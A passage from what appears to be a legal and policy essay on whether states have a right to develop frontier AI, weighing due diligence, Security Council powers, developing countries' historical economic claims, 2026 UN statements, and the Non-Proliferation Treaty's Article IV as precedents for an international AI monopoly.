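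Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers AI. Foster (2024), in *Due Regard for Future Generations?*, describes a general obligation to protect the legal rights and interests of other states, which would be broad enough to include it. State practice in cyberspace suggests a narrower duty. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, states have accepted due diligence there as part of a voluntary framework, and only some argue that it is binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025.

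Under the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, a state may carry on a hazardous activity but must take precautions to protect its neighbours. The articles grew out of work that the Commission began in 1978, according to a United Nations history, on liability for harm from acts that international law does not prohibit. They cover only harm through "physical consequences", so they would apply more easily to a pathogen made with an AI system's help than to a mass theft of data.

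### What care would require of a state training a dangerous system

Under the climate opinion, due diligence is a duty of conduct. A state must do what it reasonably can to prevent harm, but it does not violate this duty merely because harm occurs.

If the same standard applied to frontier AI, a government would need laws that bind private laboratories, and officials to enforce them. It would have to look for evidence of danger, assess the risks of especially large training runs before they began, and where necessary notify and consult the countries at risk. Nonbinding international standards would also count, so a government that ignored widely accepted tests would find it harder to show that it had taken care. The Court also expects more of states with greater capabilities, so the United States and China would have to do the most.

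A state could do all this and keep its frontier programme. The duty would become a prohibition only if no safeguard could make the activity acceptably safe. The state would then have to refrain from training the system, which is always one of the means at its disposal. Many supporters of a monopoly think this is already true of frontier AI or soon will be. Even then, the duty would require a state to stop, not to transfer the work to an international body. The countries hosting that body's data centres would owe the rest of the world the same care.

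Military systems raise a further difficulty because states have a right of self-defence. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice did not accept that environmental treaties were meant to deprive a state of that right. A government that described its frontier AI programme as essential to its defence would certainly quote that passage.

### Whether an uncertain catastrophe is enough

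Nobody can calculate the chance that a frontier system will cause a global disaster, and experts disagree about whether the danger is real. The law does not require proof of harm in advance. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice considered the probability and severity of harm together, so that a graver possible harm calls for greater care. It agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

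A low probability of disaster can also count as a risk in environmental law. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, included "a low probability of disastrous impacts" in its definition of risk. Its resolution concerns the environment beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest case that existing international law obliges states to act. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. They argue that this principle has spread from environmental law to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and is now a general principle of international law. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges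 governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI's risk to human survival even though that risk is unproven.

They offer some evidence that the danger is plausible, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. They compare today's position with that of small island states in the 1991 climate talks, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They also cite a European Court of Human Rights judgment that Romania violated residents' rights by failing to evaluate industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

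The argument is weakest where it extends the precautionary principle beyond environmental law, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority themselves. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that the principle had not yet been authoritatively formulated outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel said it knew of no authoritative international ruling that precaution was a general or customary principle. Druzin and colleagues also consider whether developers should have to prove a system safe before proceeding, which would come much closer to a ban, but they concede that this reading lacks enough international support. In Pulp Mills, the Court refused to reverse the burden of proof.

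The climate opinion, issued a few months after their article appeared, only partly supports their argument. The Court treated precaution, where it applies, as a guide to the care states must take. But it set a stringent standard for climate change because the risk was "indisputably established", and the risk of catastrophe from AI is not. An uncertain danger is probably enough to require a government to investigate and take precautions. That duty is much weaker than a ban on national development.

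The climate opinion also includes a duty to co-operate. States must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. If a similar duty applied to AI, a government might have to take part seriously in talks about a monopoly, but it would not have to agree to one.

### How the Security Council can override a refusal

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so other states cannot remove a state's liberty to develop AI by majority vote. The nine founders in Forethought's design could agree to give up frontier training, but their treaty alone would not bind Brazil. A widely followed ban might in time become customary law, which binds states that never signed. Even then, a state that had objected consistently while the custom was forming would normally be exempt.

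The UN Security Council can impose a measure on a state that has not agreed to it, which a treaty cannot do. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that all members must carry out. These orders prevail over members' other treaty obligations, and the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not block them. In a sense, members consented to such orders when they joined the UN, but only in general terms.

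The UN Security Council takes a broad view of what threatens peace. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, so a dangerous training run could presumably qualify. It has also ordered individual states to stop sensitive technical work, and in 2006 it required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. India and some other states were uneasy about the Council's fifteen members making law for all states.

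The 2004 resolution is the nearest precedent for a general order on AI. A similar resolution could require all governments to stop private companies from training frontier models, which would cover most of today's developers. But the 2004 resolution did not prohibit governments themselves from possessing anything. An order that permanently barred every state from a technology and reserved it to one international body would have no precedent, and many governments would argue that the Council had exceeded its powers.

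The leading AI powers have a simpler defence, which is their veto in the Security Council. A Chapter VII decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on Chapter VII measures. The United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier AI, could therefore veto any order to close their own laboratories or those of a friendly country. A country with neither a veto nor a powerful protector could lose its liberty to develop frontier AI by order of the Council.

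Trager and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency only refers violations to the UN Security Council, which might not act. An international monopoly on frontier AI that left enforcement to the Council would have the same weakness, so its treaty would need penalties that members could impose without a Council vote.

### Where international lawyers disagree

Recent writers disagree about whether sovereignty includes a right to build AI or only a right to regulate it. Chen's *AI Sovereignty* defines the term to include both a state's control over developing AI and its right to govern AI by its own laws and values. He bases this on an analogy with cyber sovereignty, which is itself a disputed idea. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) treats training frontier models as an ambition and setting national rules on deployment as a right. It adds that the ambition creates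 competition, which can make a country less willing to accept outside safety limits. Under this distinction, states that gave up training frontier models to a monopoly would keep their right to regulate how AI is deployed.

Writers also disagree about whether new law is needed. An article in Just Security argues that governments should not overlook the technology-neutral international law they already have. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, thinks that law comes into play too late, after the harm is done. He would turn due diligence into continuous management of risks before they materialise, and he argues that some technologies need collective limits that do not depend on each state's consent. This proposed reform would remove the immunity that now protects a state outside a treaty. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial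 Intelligence*, is more sceptical of the whole approach because he thinks the categories of international law miss the political economy of AI. His objection has some force, since a country's legal liberty to build a frontier model has little value if a handful of foreign companies decide whether it gets the chips.

The positions governments take will probably depend on what they expect to gain. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes this pattern in the older dispute over cyberattacks. A strict rule of sovereignty protects a state from foreign intrusion but also restricts its own operations abroad, and governments have argued accordingly. A country with frontier AI laboratories has reason to read the duty of care narrowly and defend the liberty to build. A country without them may want to hold the United States and China to the strictest possible duty today while keeping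 its own liberty to build later. However, any precedent it wins would also bind it if it ever built a frontier system.

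## Developing countries' claims, from the New International Economic Order to AI

For a country without chips or engineers, the legal freedom to build frontier AI has little immediate use. Long before AI, developing countries wanted more than freedom from interference. Between 1962 and 1986 they used their growing majority in the UN General Assembly to claim control of their own minerals, then a share in rich countries' technology, and then a human right to development. Many of them now make similar claims about AI, and an international monopoly could satisfy some of these much more easily than others.

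### Control of the mines

In the 1950s foreign companies ran many of the oilfields and copper mines of Asia, Africa and Latin America, often under concessions from colonial governments. On 14 December 1962 the UN General Assembly declared in resolution 1803 that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. The vote was 87 to 2, with France and South Africa against and 12 abstentions. Most of the abstentions came from the Soviet Union and its allies, which had wanted an unrestricted right to nationalise foreign property.

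The United States and Britain voted in favour. They could accept the text because it required a government that nationalised a foreign company to pay "appropriate compensation" in accordance with international law. The American delegation took this to mean prompt, adequate and effective payment, the standard the United States had long demanded.

The principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources has lasted, and in 2005 the International Court of Justice recognised it as customary law in a case that the Democratic Republic of Congo had brought against Uganda. But it only gives a state authority over what is already on its territory, such as cobalt ore. It doesn't require other countries to teach that state how to refine cobalt, or to sell it the electronics that contain it.

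### A claim on other countries' technology

By 1974 developing countries were asking for that too. Oil exporters had roughly quadrupled the price of oil within a few months, and governments that exported copper or bauxite hoped to do the same. The UN General Assembly held a special session at the request of Algeria's president, Houari Boumediene, and on 1 May 1974 it adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order.

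According to the declaration, developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people and 30 per cent of its income. They demanded better prices for their exports, control over multinational companies and a larger role in running the monetary system. They also wanted access to modern science and technology, and help creating their own technology. The Assembly adopted the declaration without a vote, but the United States, West Germany, Japan and others entered reservations. The American ambassador, John Scali, complained that complex problems should not be settled by forcing a text through.

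Mexico's president Luis Echeverría proposed the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States in 1972. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 12 December 1974 by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The countries that owned most of the technology the majority wanted did not support it. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against, and Canada, France, Italy and Japan were among those that abstained.

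Western governments objected mainly to Article 2, not to the provisions on technology. The article left compensation for nationalised property to the laws and courts of the state that had taken it, and dropped the reference to international law that had made the 1962 resolution acceptable. Western governments also disliked an article protecting associations of commodity producers, which they regarded as cartels.

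Article 13 gives every state a "right to benefit from the advances and developments in science and technology". Under it, all states should promote technology transfer, with proper regard for the interests of the technology's owners and recipients. Developed countries should also help developing ones build up their own research and create "indigenous technology".

An AI monopolist could respect the right to benefit by supplying its products to everyone on good terms. Supporting other countries' indigenous technology would be harder, because nobody else could apply what they had learned at the frontier. But Article 13 contains no right to make any particular technology. Article 7 comes closer, because it lets each state choose the means and goals of its development.

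Article 32 also creates a problem for a monopoly, because it forbids a state to use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Forethought's design would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that kept training frontier systems, which is the kind of coercion the Charter's drafters had in mind.

The Charter is a General Assembly resolution, though, and such resolutions are mostly recommendations. In a 1977 arbitration over Libya's nationalisation of two American oil companies' property, the arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, had to decide which UN texts reflected the law. He accepted the 1962 resolution because both rich and poor countries had voted for it, but rejected the Charter's rule on compensation because the main investing countries had opposed it. By the same reasoning, a majority vote for a right to AI technology would have little legal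 force unless the countries that have the technology also voted for it.

### Why buying the product was not enough

These demands rested on an economic theory about latecomers. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who later became the first head of the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, published it in 1950, as did Hans Singer, a German-born economist at the UN. According to the theory, a country that exports cocoa and imports tractors must export more and more cocoa to buy each tractor. One reason is that as people elsewhere get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on cocoa and a larger share on manufactured goods. The other is that competition among cocoa growers passes efficiency gains on to buyers as lower prices, while tractor companies and their workers keep more of theirs as profits and wages. Under the theory, the country can escape this problem only by making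 machines itself.

Later research moderately supports the price theory. Many commodities became cheaper relative to manufactured goods over the twentieth century, but the decline was slow, and long booms interrupted it.

The other half of the theory, about learning, applies better to AI. People who run a factory learn why it breaks down, train their successors and start firms that supply it, while people who only buy its output learn just to use it. Friedrich List made this argument for Germany in 1841, when Britain was the industrial leader. He accused the British of using tariffs to climb to the top and then kicking away the ladder by preaching free trade.

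Applied to AI, the argument is that a country whose companies rent a foreign model over the internet will gain experience in using models rather than building them. Its best engineers will emigrate or write applications, and each new generation of models will leave it as dependent as the last. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that developing countries must be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He objected to the Global South hosting data centres and supplying their water, land and energy while others made the decisions about AI.

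Unlike a tractor, which is no help in designing a tractor factory, a capable AI system could help a country learn to set up almost any industry except the one its treaty forbade, frontier AI development. How much the country would lose by giving up that industry depends on whether the skills gained in frontier training are useful elsewhere, and there is still little evidence on this.

### Two steelworks

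Many economists replied that the obstacle was often within developing countries themselves. A company can hand over blueprints and machines, but the buyer also needs engineers who understand them, managers who can run the plant, reliable electricity and customers. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity.

In the late 1960s South Korea wanted an integrated steel mill, and an American-led group of companies agreed to help build one. The World Bank doubted that the project made sense for such a poor country, and the financing fell through in 1969. South Korea turned to Japan, which supplied money it owed under a 1965 settlement, along with equipment and training. The mill at Pohang began production in 1973, and its owner, POSCO, became one of the largest steelmakers in the world.

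Nigeria began its own integrated steelworks at Ajaokuta around 1980, with Soviet technology and engineers. It has spent billions of dollars on the plant, which has never made steel from ore on a commercial scale. Nigeria had access to the technology, but the project suffered from years of delay, unfinished railways, disputed contracts and changes of government.

The comparison only partly supports the sceptics. South Korea acquired much of its capacity by building things that foreign advisers thought premature, so a rule requiring countries to have the capacity before they try would have stopped it. South Korea could also turn to other partners when its first ones failed. Latecomers have often obtained technology by playing one supplier off against another, as Chinese officials later did when they offered foreign carmakers access to the Chinese market in return for joint ventures. If there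 were only one developer of frontier AI, latecomers would have no other supplier of it to approach.

The same disagreement over capacity has returned with AI. The World Bank believes AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, provided they fill gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported both figures. Both gains depend on conditions that neither a right to build nor a share in a monopoly would supply. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) likewise blames persistent structural barriers for unequal access.

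### The code that governments never finished

The New International Economic Order's programme of action called for an international code of conduct on technology transfer. Governments began negotiating the code at a conference in Geneva in October 1978 and held the last of six sessions in 1985. They agreed on much of the text but not on what would have given it force.

Developing countries wanted a binding treaty, while Western governments would accept only voluntary guidelines. They also disagreed about the conditions a company could attach when licensing a process, such as forbidding the buyer to adapt it, do competing research or export the product. Western negotiators wanted to condemn such conditions only when they restricted competition, while developing countries also wanted to condemn those that held back development. The negotiators also could not agree on which country's law and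 courts should decide disputes. Further consultations failed, and by the mid-1990s governments had dropped the project.

Leading AI companies' terms of service now include similar clauses, which forbid customers to use a model's output to develop a competing model. An international monopolist would have a stronger reason to impose such a condition, since anyone who evaded it could be helping to break the treaty.

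By then the wider programme had collapsed as well. At a summit in Cancún in 1981, Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher showed no interest in global negotiations. Commodity prices fell in the early 1980s, and in 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts. Many of the governments that had demanded a new order were soon asking the International Monetary Fund for loans. In 1995 the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property strengthened technology owners' position by requiring patents to last at least twenty years. The agreement obliges rich members to encourage their companies to transfer technology, but only to the least developed countries.

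The UN General Assembly was still using the phrase in December 2022, when it adopted another resolution entitled "Towards a New International Economic Order". The United States and the European Union's members voted against it.

The developing countries wanted more international authority over the economy, provided they had the votes to direct it, so their claims were not a defence of national independence against international institutions. In the 1970s they even backed an international body that would mine the deep seabed. An international monopoly on frontier AI that served poor countries well would have some precedent in their programme.

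### A right that belongs to people

On 4 December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany, Japan, Israel and four Nordic countries abstained. American officials objected to treating development as an entitlement because they feared it would become a legal claim to aid. They also objected to placing the claims of whole peoples beside the civil rights of individuals.

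The declaration defines the right as a human right that belongs to every person and all peoples. Governments are responsible for fulfilling it through national policies and cooperation with one another. A state that invokes it against an AI monopoly must therefore argue on its people's behalf. If the monopolist's systems cured diseases and raised incomes sooner than a national programme could, the declaration might support giving up the programme.

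The opposing argument relies on Article 1, which entitles people to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development. Someone who receives benefits from abroad enjoys development without contributing much to it. The declaration also links the right to development to self-determination, and it would be hard to call a country self-determining if a foreign council decided what its scientists may work on.

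Supporters have tried to turn the declaration into a treaty. Experts produced a first draft in 2020. In October 2023 the UN Human Rights Council sent a draft covenant to the General Assembly, despite opposition from Western members who do not want binding obligations. The covenant remains a draft, and the United States would almost certainly not ratify it even if the Assembly adopted it.

### The first AI resolution on capacity

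On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, by consensus. China drafted it, and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. It covers only non-military AI. It encourages states to help developing countries with training, research and infrastructure, and calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that suits China's complaints about American chip controls.

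The demands in the resolution are much weaker than those in the 1974 texts. It refers to technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner free to refuse. This helps explain why it won the consensus that the Charter lacked. A government therefore cannot rely on the resolution for a claim-right to chips or models. The resolution also does not address whether states may build frontier systems.

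### Seven governments in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main passages from both meetings. None of the speakers was responding to a proposal for a monopoly. Seven of the governments asked for quite different things.

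| Government | What it asked for | Main kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| India | National models that fit national priorities | Freedom to build |
| Nigeria | No surrender of its technological future to fear | Freedom to build, by implication |
| Pakistan | Decisions in UN forums open to every state; no "gatekeeping" | A say in the rules |
| DR Congo | A capacity-building fund and a part in writing standards | Access and a say in the rules |
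| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Technology transfer |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape | A say in the rules |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more industry in Africa | A say in the rules |

India made the clearest claim to a right to build AI. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that countries have a right to decide what their AI sector looks like, including through each nation's pursuit of "the development of its own models" (webindia123, *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA*, 2026). *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (IANS, 2026) paraphrases him as adding that countries should not have to follow a single path. If that paraphrase is fair, his view is hard to reconcile with leaving frontier AI to a single developer.

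Later in the speech, Jaishankar defended the Global South's "right to industrialize", a phrase similar to the language of 1974. But he was complaining about unfair trade practices and closed markets, and did not apply the phrase to limits on AI.

"Its own models" could be smaller than frontier models. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁴ that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for MAGIC. India could train a respectable model for its own languages without breaking such a treaty, though it would have less room each time the consortium lowered the limit.

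India has already been somewhat wary of international bodies that might exceed their mandates. When the UN's scientific panel on AI met member states in June, Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, insisted that the panel keep to the mandate those states had agreed. The panel only writes reports, so India would presumably worry much more about a consortium that could tighten a ban on its own authority.

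India wants access as well. Its Permanent Mission to the UN has argued that bringing compute, data, skills and safety to every country would close the AI divide. The mission has also claimed a part in shaping global AI, arguing that emerging and developing economies will have most of its future users. A monopoly could do much to meet both demands.

Nigeria's statement is harder to classify. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used in war and listed what it could do for health care, farming and schools. He clearly rejected fear as a reason to hold Nigeria back, and a ban on training frontier AI would rest largely on that fear. But he did not claim that Nigeria should train such systems, and he might have been content with generous access to them.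 The address, printed in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), opens with an appeal to restore trust in international institutions. In 2025 Shettima had complained of exclusion, telling the Assembly that AI must stand for "Africa Included", according to the United Nations (2025).

Pakistan came closest to discussing a monopoly. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few states set the pace while restrictions held back the rest. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported that he also wanted people to stay in control of how fast AI's capabilities grow.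 So he was not against limits as such, but he objected to a handful of companies or governments setting them.

A year earlier Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, had said that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Both ministers seem to have had a few powerful countries and companies in mind. An international monopoly that closed the American and Chinese programmes along with everyone else's would address part of this complaint, since nobody could race ahead while Pakistan waited. Part of the complaint would remain if former employees of the American laboratories ran the new institution from American data centres. Pakistan is a founding member of China's planned AI cooperation organisation.

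The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported a proposed fund for building AI capacity and reminded the Assembly that AI hardware depends on minerals such as cobalt. Her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She then objected to standards that those countries had little part in writing. A seat in the institution could remedy that, but being more than a user requires real influence over the technology. Congolese scientists could help to design a shared system without having that influence, and their country would then still be a mere user.

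Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, came closest to Article 13 by asking for technology transfer, skills and affordable access to modern technology. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules. Like Suminwa, he connected AI to minerals, and he wanted Africa to process more of its own ore and develop more technology. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have undisputed sovereignty over their ore under the 1962 principle, which South Africa's apartheid government refused to support. They can use that ore to bargain, but the principle gives them no right to the chips.

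### Which demands a monopoly could meet

Governments that want a say in the rules could get one from an international monopoly, perhaps a larger one than they have now, because no treaty currently gives Barbados a vote on what American or Chinese companies train. The monopoly would have to be much more open than the existing proposals. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Forethought's plan, with its American voting majority, would not meet her standard or Dar's. Universal membership with equal votes would meet both, but the United States would be unlikely to hand over its laboratories on those terms.

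A monopoly could also provide access by selling its services cheaply to poor countries, putting data centres there and paying for training. In September, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub that would do some of this without any ban.

Technology transfer is only partly compatible with a monopoly. The monopolist could pass on what a country needs to run and adapt powerful models, or to train models below the limit, which may be all that Bangladesh wants. It could also recruit engineers from every member state, so that some of them learned how to build frontier systems. But these engineers could not use that knowledge at home, and the non-compete clauses in MAGIC would be meant to stop them from doing so. In 1974 developing countries asked for technology so that they could eventually make it themselves, and a monopoly would have to deny them that ability at the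 frontier.

A monopoly cannot meet a country's demand to build frontier systems at home, however much the monopolist shares, because each national programme would be an exception to the ban. If India's claim extends to the frontier, the only possible concessions are a higher limit on what countries may build or a date on which the ban ends.

Governments also move between these demands. In a September speech, Mottley asked for a part in shaping the rules. At the Bridgetown summit in November, she wanted every country, on its own terms, to have the chance to build, test and use AI. A treaty that gave each state an equal vote would meet her September demand, but it would meet the November one only if she meant systems below the frontier.

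Kenya and South Africa signed the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, so not all developing countries see controls on AI as an attempt to hold them back. The Call fits Lamola's speech well, because its tests would apply mostly to American and Chinese models and the institution it suggests might give African states a say. Signing required very little of Kenya and South Africa, since neither has a frontier programme to regulate and both would stay free to start one. Neither government has had to decide whether it would also give up that freedom.

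## The right to peaceful nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The developing countries' demands of 1974 rested on non-binding resolutions, whereas the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is binding. Nearly every state has promised under the treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and Article IV preserves each member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The NPT is the closest precedent for states giving up part of a dangerous technology and keeping the rest.

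### The exchange

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and has 191 parties (Pandey, 2026, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire any, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civil nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

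States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received two promises in return. Article IV promises cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the main benefit for these states was that their potential enemies also promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. His argument appears in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski, 2010), a collection of essays by critics of the usual reading of Article IV.

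### A right with a condition

Article IV begins, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of the parties to develop peaceful nuclear energy. This wording assumes that states already have the right. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, regards it as part of a state's broader sovereign right to use natural resources. On his reading, the treaty protects an existing liberty that states outside the treaty also have.

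Lawyers disagree about what "inalienable" means. Pandey takes it to mean that nobody can take the right away or give it away. Christopher Ford, a former American official who wrote a chapter on Article IV in Sokolski's collection, thinks it may mean only that a state cannot transfer the right to another state, or that the word may be there only for emphasis. Romania proposed calling the right "absolute", but the drafting committee declined.

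In practice, governments have treated the right as one they can agree not to use. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium on its territory. It then bought four reactors from South Korea. If the right were inalienable in the strongest sense, that promise would have been void, and so would a similar promise about frontier AI.

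Under Article IV, states have this right "without discrimination". Robert Zarate, another contributor to Sokolski's collection, connects these words to the treaty's preamble, which says that the benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all parties. He concludes that suppliers may deny a state a particular technology as long as the state gets the benefits in some other way. Supporters of an AI monopoly would need a similar argument. But Article IV protects "research, production and use", and a country that only receives electricity or medical isotopes does neither the research nor the production.

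Finally, states must exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them. Article II forbids the other parties to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article IV therefore does not protect a civil programme that serves as cover for a weapon. The clause does not mention the inspections that Article III requires, but the parties agreed at their 2000 review conference that the right depends on those too.

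### What suppliers promised, and what they refused to promise

The second paragraph of Article IV requires all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear goods and knowledge for peaceful uses, and gives each the right to take part. Parties that can must also help develop peaceful applications, with particular regard for developing countries. This paragraph goes further than the first because it puts a duty on other states.

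Several governments wanted a stronger duty. Ford's chapter describes their proposals, and a U.S. State Department telegram gives the exact wording of Mexico's 1967 proposal.

| State | What it proposed | What the final treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | A "duty to contribute", according to ability, to other countries' nuclear development | States in a position to do so "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
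| Italy | An inalienable right to obtain nuclear material for peaceful purposes | No right to be supplied with material |
| Spain | A specific reference to the entire technology of reactors and fuels | No list of technologies |
| Nigeria | A place for other countries' scientists beside those working on nuclear explosives | No such provision |
| Romania | An "absolute right" to peaceful use | An "inalienable right", with conditions |

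Ford counts Mexico's amendment as a defeat, but Mexico got much of what it wanted. Under the treaty, parties "shall" cooperate, which is an obligation, though a vaguer one than the duty measured by ability that Mexico proposed. The final text is stronger than Mexico's draft in one respect, since Mexico asked only for an exchange of information and the treaty also covers equipment and materials.

The other rejections are better evidence that the drafters did not intend to force anyone to supply a particular item. According to Goodman, the United States told the other negotiators that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override export controls or intellectual property rights. The United States had drafted the text jointly with the Soviet Union, so its explanation is good evidence of what the drafters meant. Ford, representing the United States at the 2005 review conference, argued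 that "fullest possible" implies that cooperation may have limits (Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*).

Under this paragraph, a supplier would find it hard to defend refusing all nuclear cooperation with developing countries, but it would have a good defence for selling a country reactors while refusing it enrichment machines.

### One process for fuel and bombs

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share. A modern plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it at high speed in cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle, which is slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs typically use about 90 per cent. The same kind of centrifuge can produce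 both, because operators only have to repeat the process to reach the higher level.

Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Starting with 1,000 atoms, a plant that lost no uranium-235 would have to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel, and only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel and its own centrifuges is much closer to a bomb than one might think from the percentages. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, creates a similar problem because the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a weapon.

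A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad receives uranium enriched to about 4 per cent. This uranium cannot be made into a bomb without further enrichment, and inspectors can count the fuel rods.

The NPT does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. The United States told other negotiators that enrichment was allowed if the IAEA inspected both the process and the product, and Lyndon Johnson's administration told the Senate the same in 1968, as Goodman recounts. Switzerland stated during the talks that the treaty would not prohibit civil enrichment, and apparently no one contradicted it. But a Burmese delegate argued in 1966 that a promise not to make nuclear weapons would in effect mean giving up production of the material needed for them.

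Ford suggests that the drafters saw little need to settle the matter because enrichment was difficult. In 1964 a panel of American experts thought the cost and complexity of enrichment plants might deter countries from trying to make uranium bombs. Centrifuges later made enrichment much cheaper, and from the 1980s a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

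### How suppliers and the Security Council narrowed the right

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civil research. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body whose members agree on export rules. These rules go beyond the NPT. They cover dual-use equipment, which has nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and are strictest for enrichment and reprocessing.

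The NPT's members did not vote to create these rules, and many developing countries object that the rules infringe Article IV. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, trace this complaint through three UN General Assembly resolutions. China, itself a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, proposed the resolutions, and the Assembly adopted them in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support. The group's members reply that predictable conditions make trade easier, because suppliers are more willing to sell when they trust buyers not to misuse the goods.

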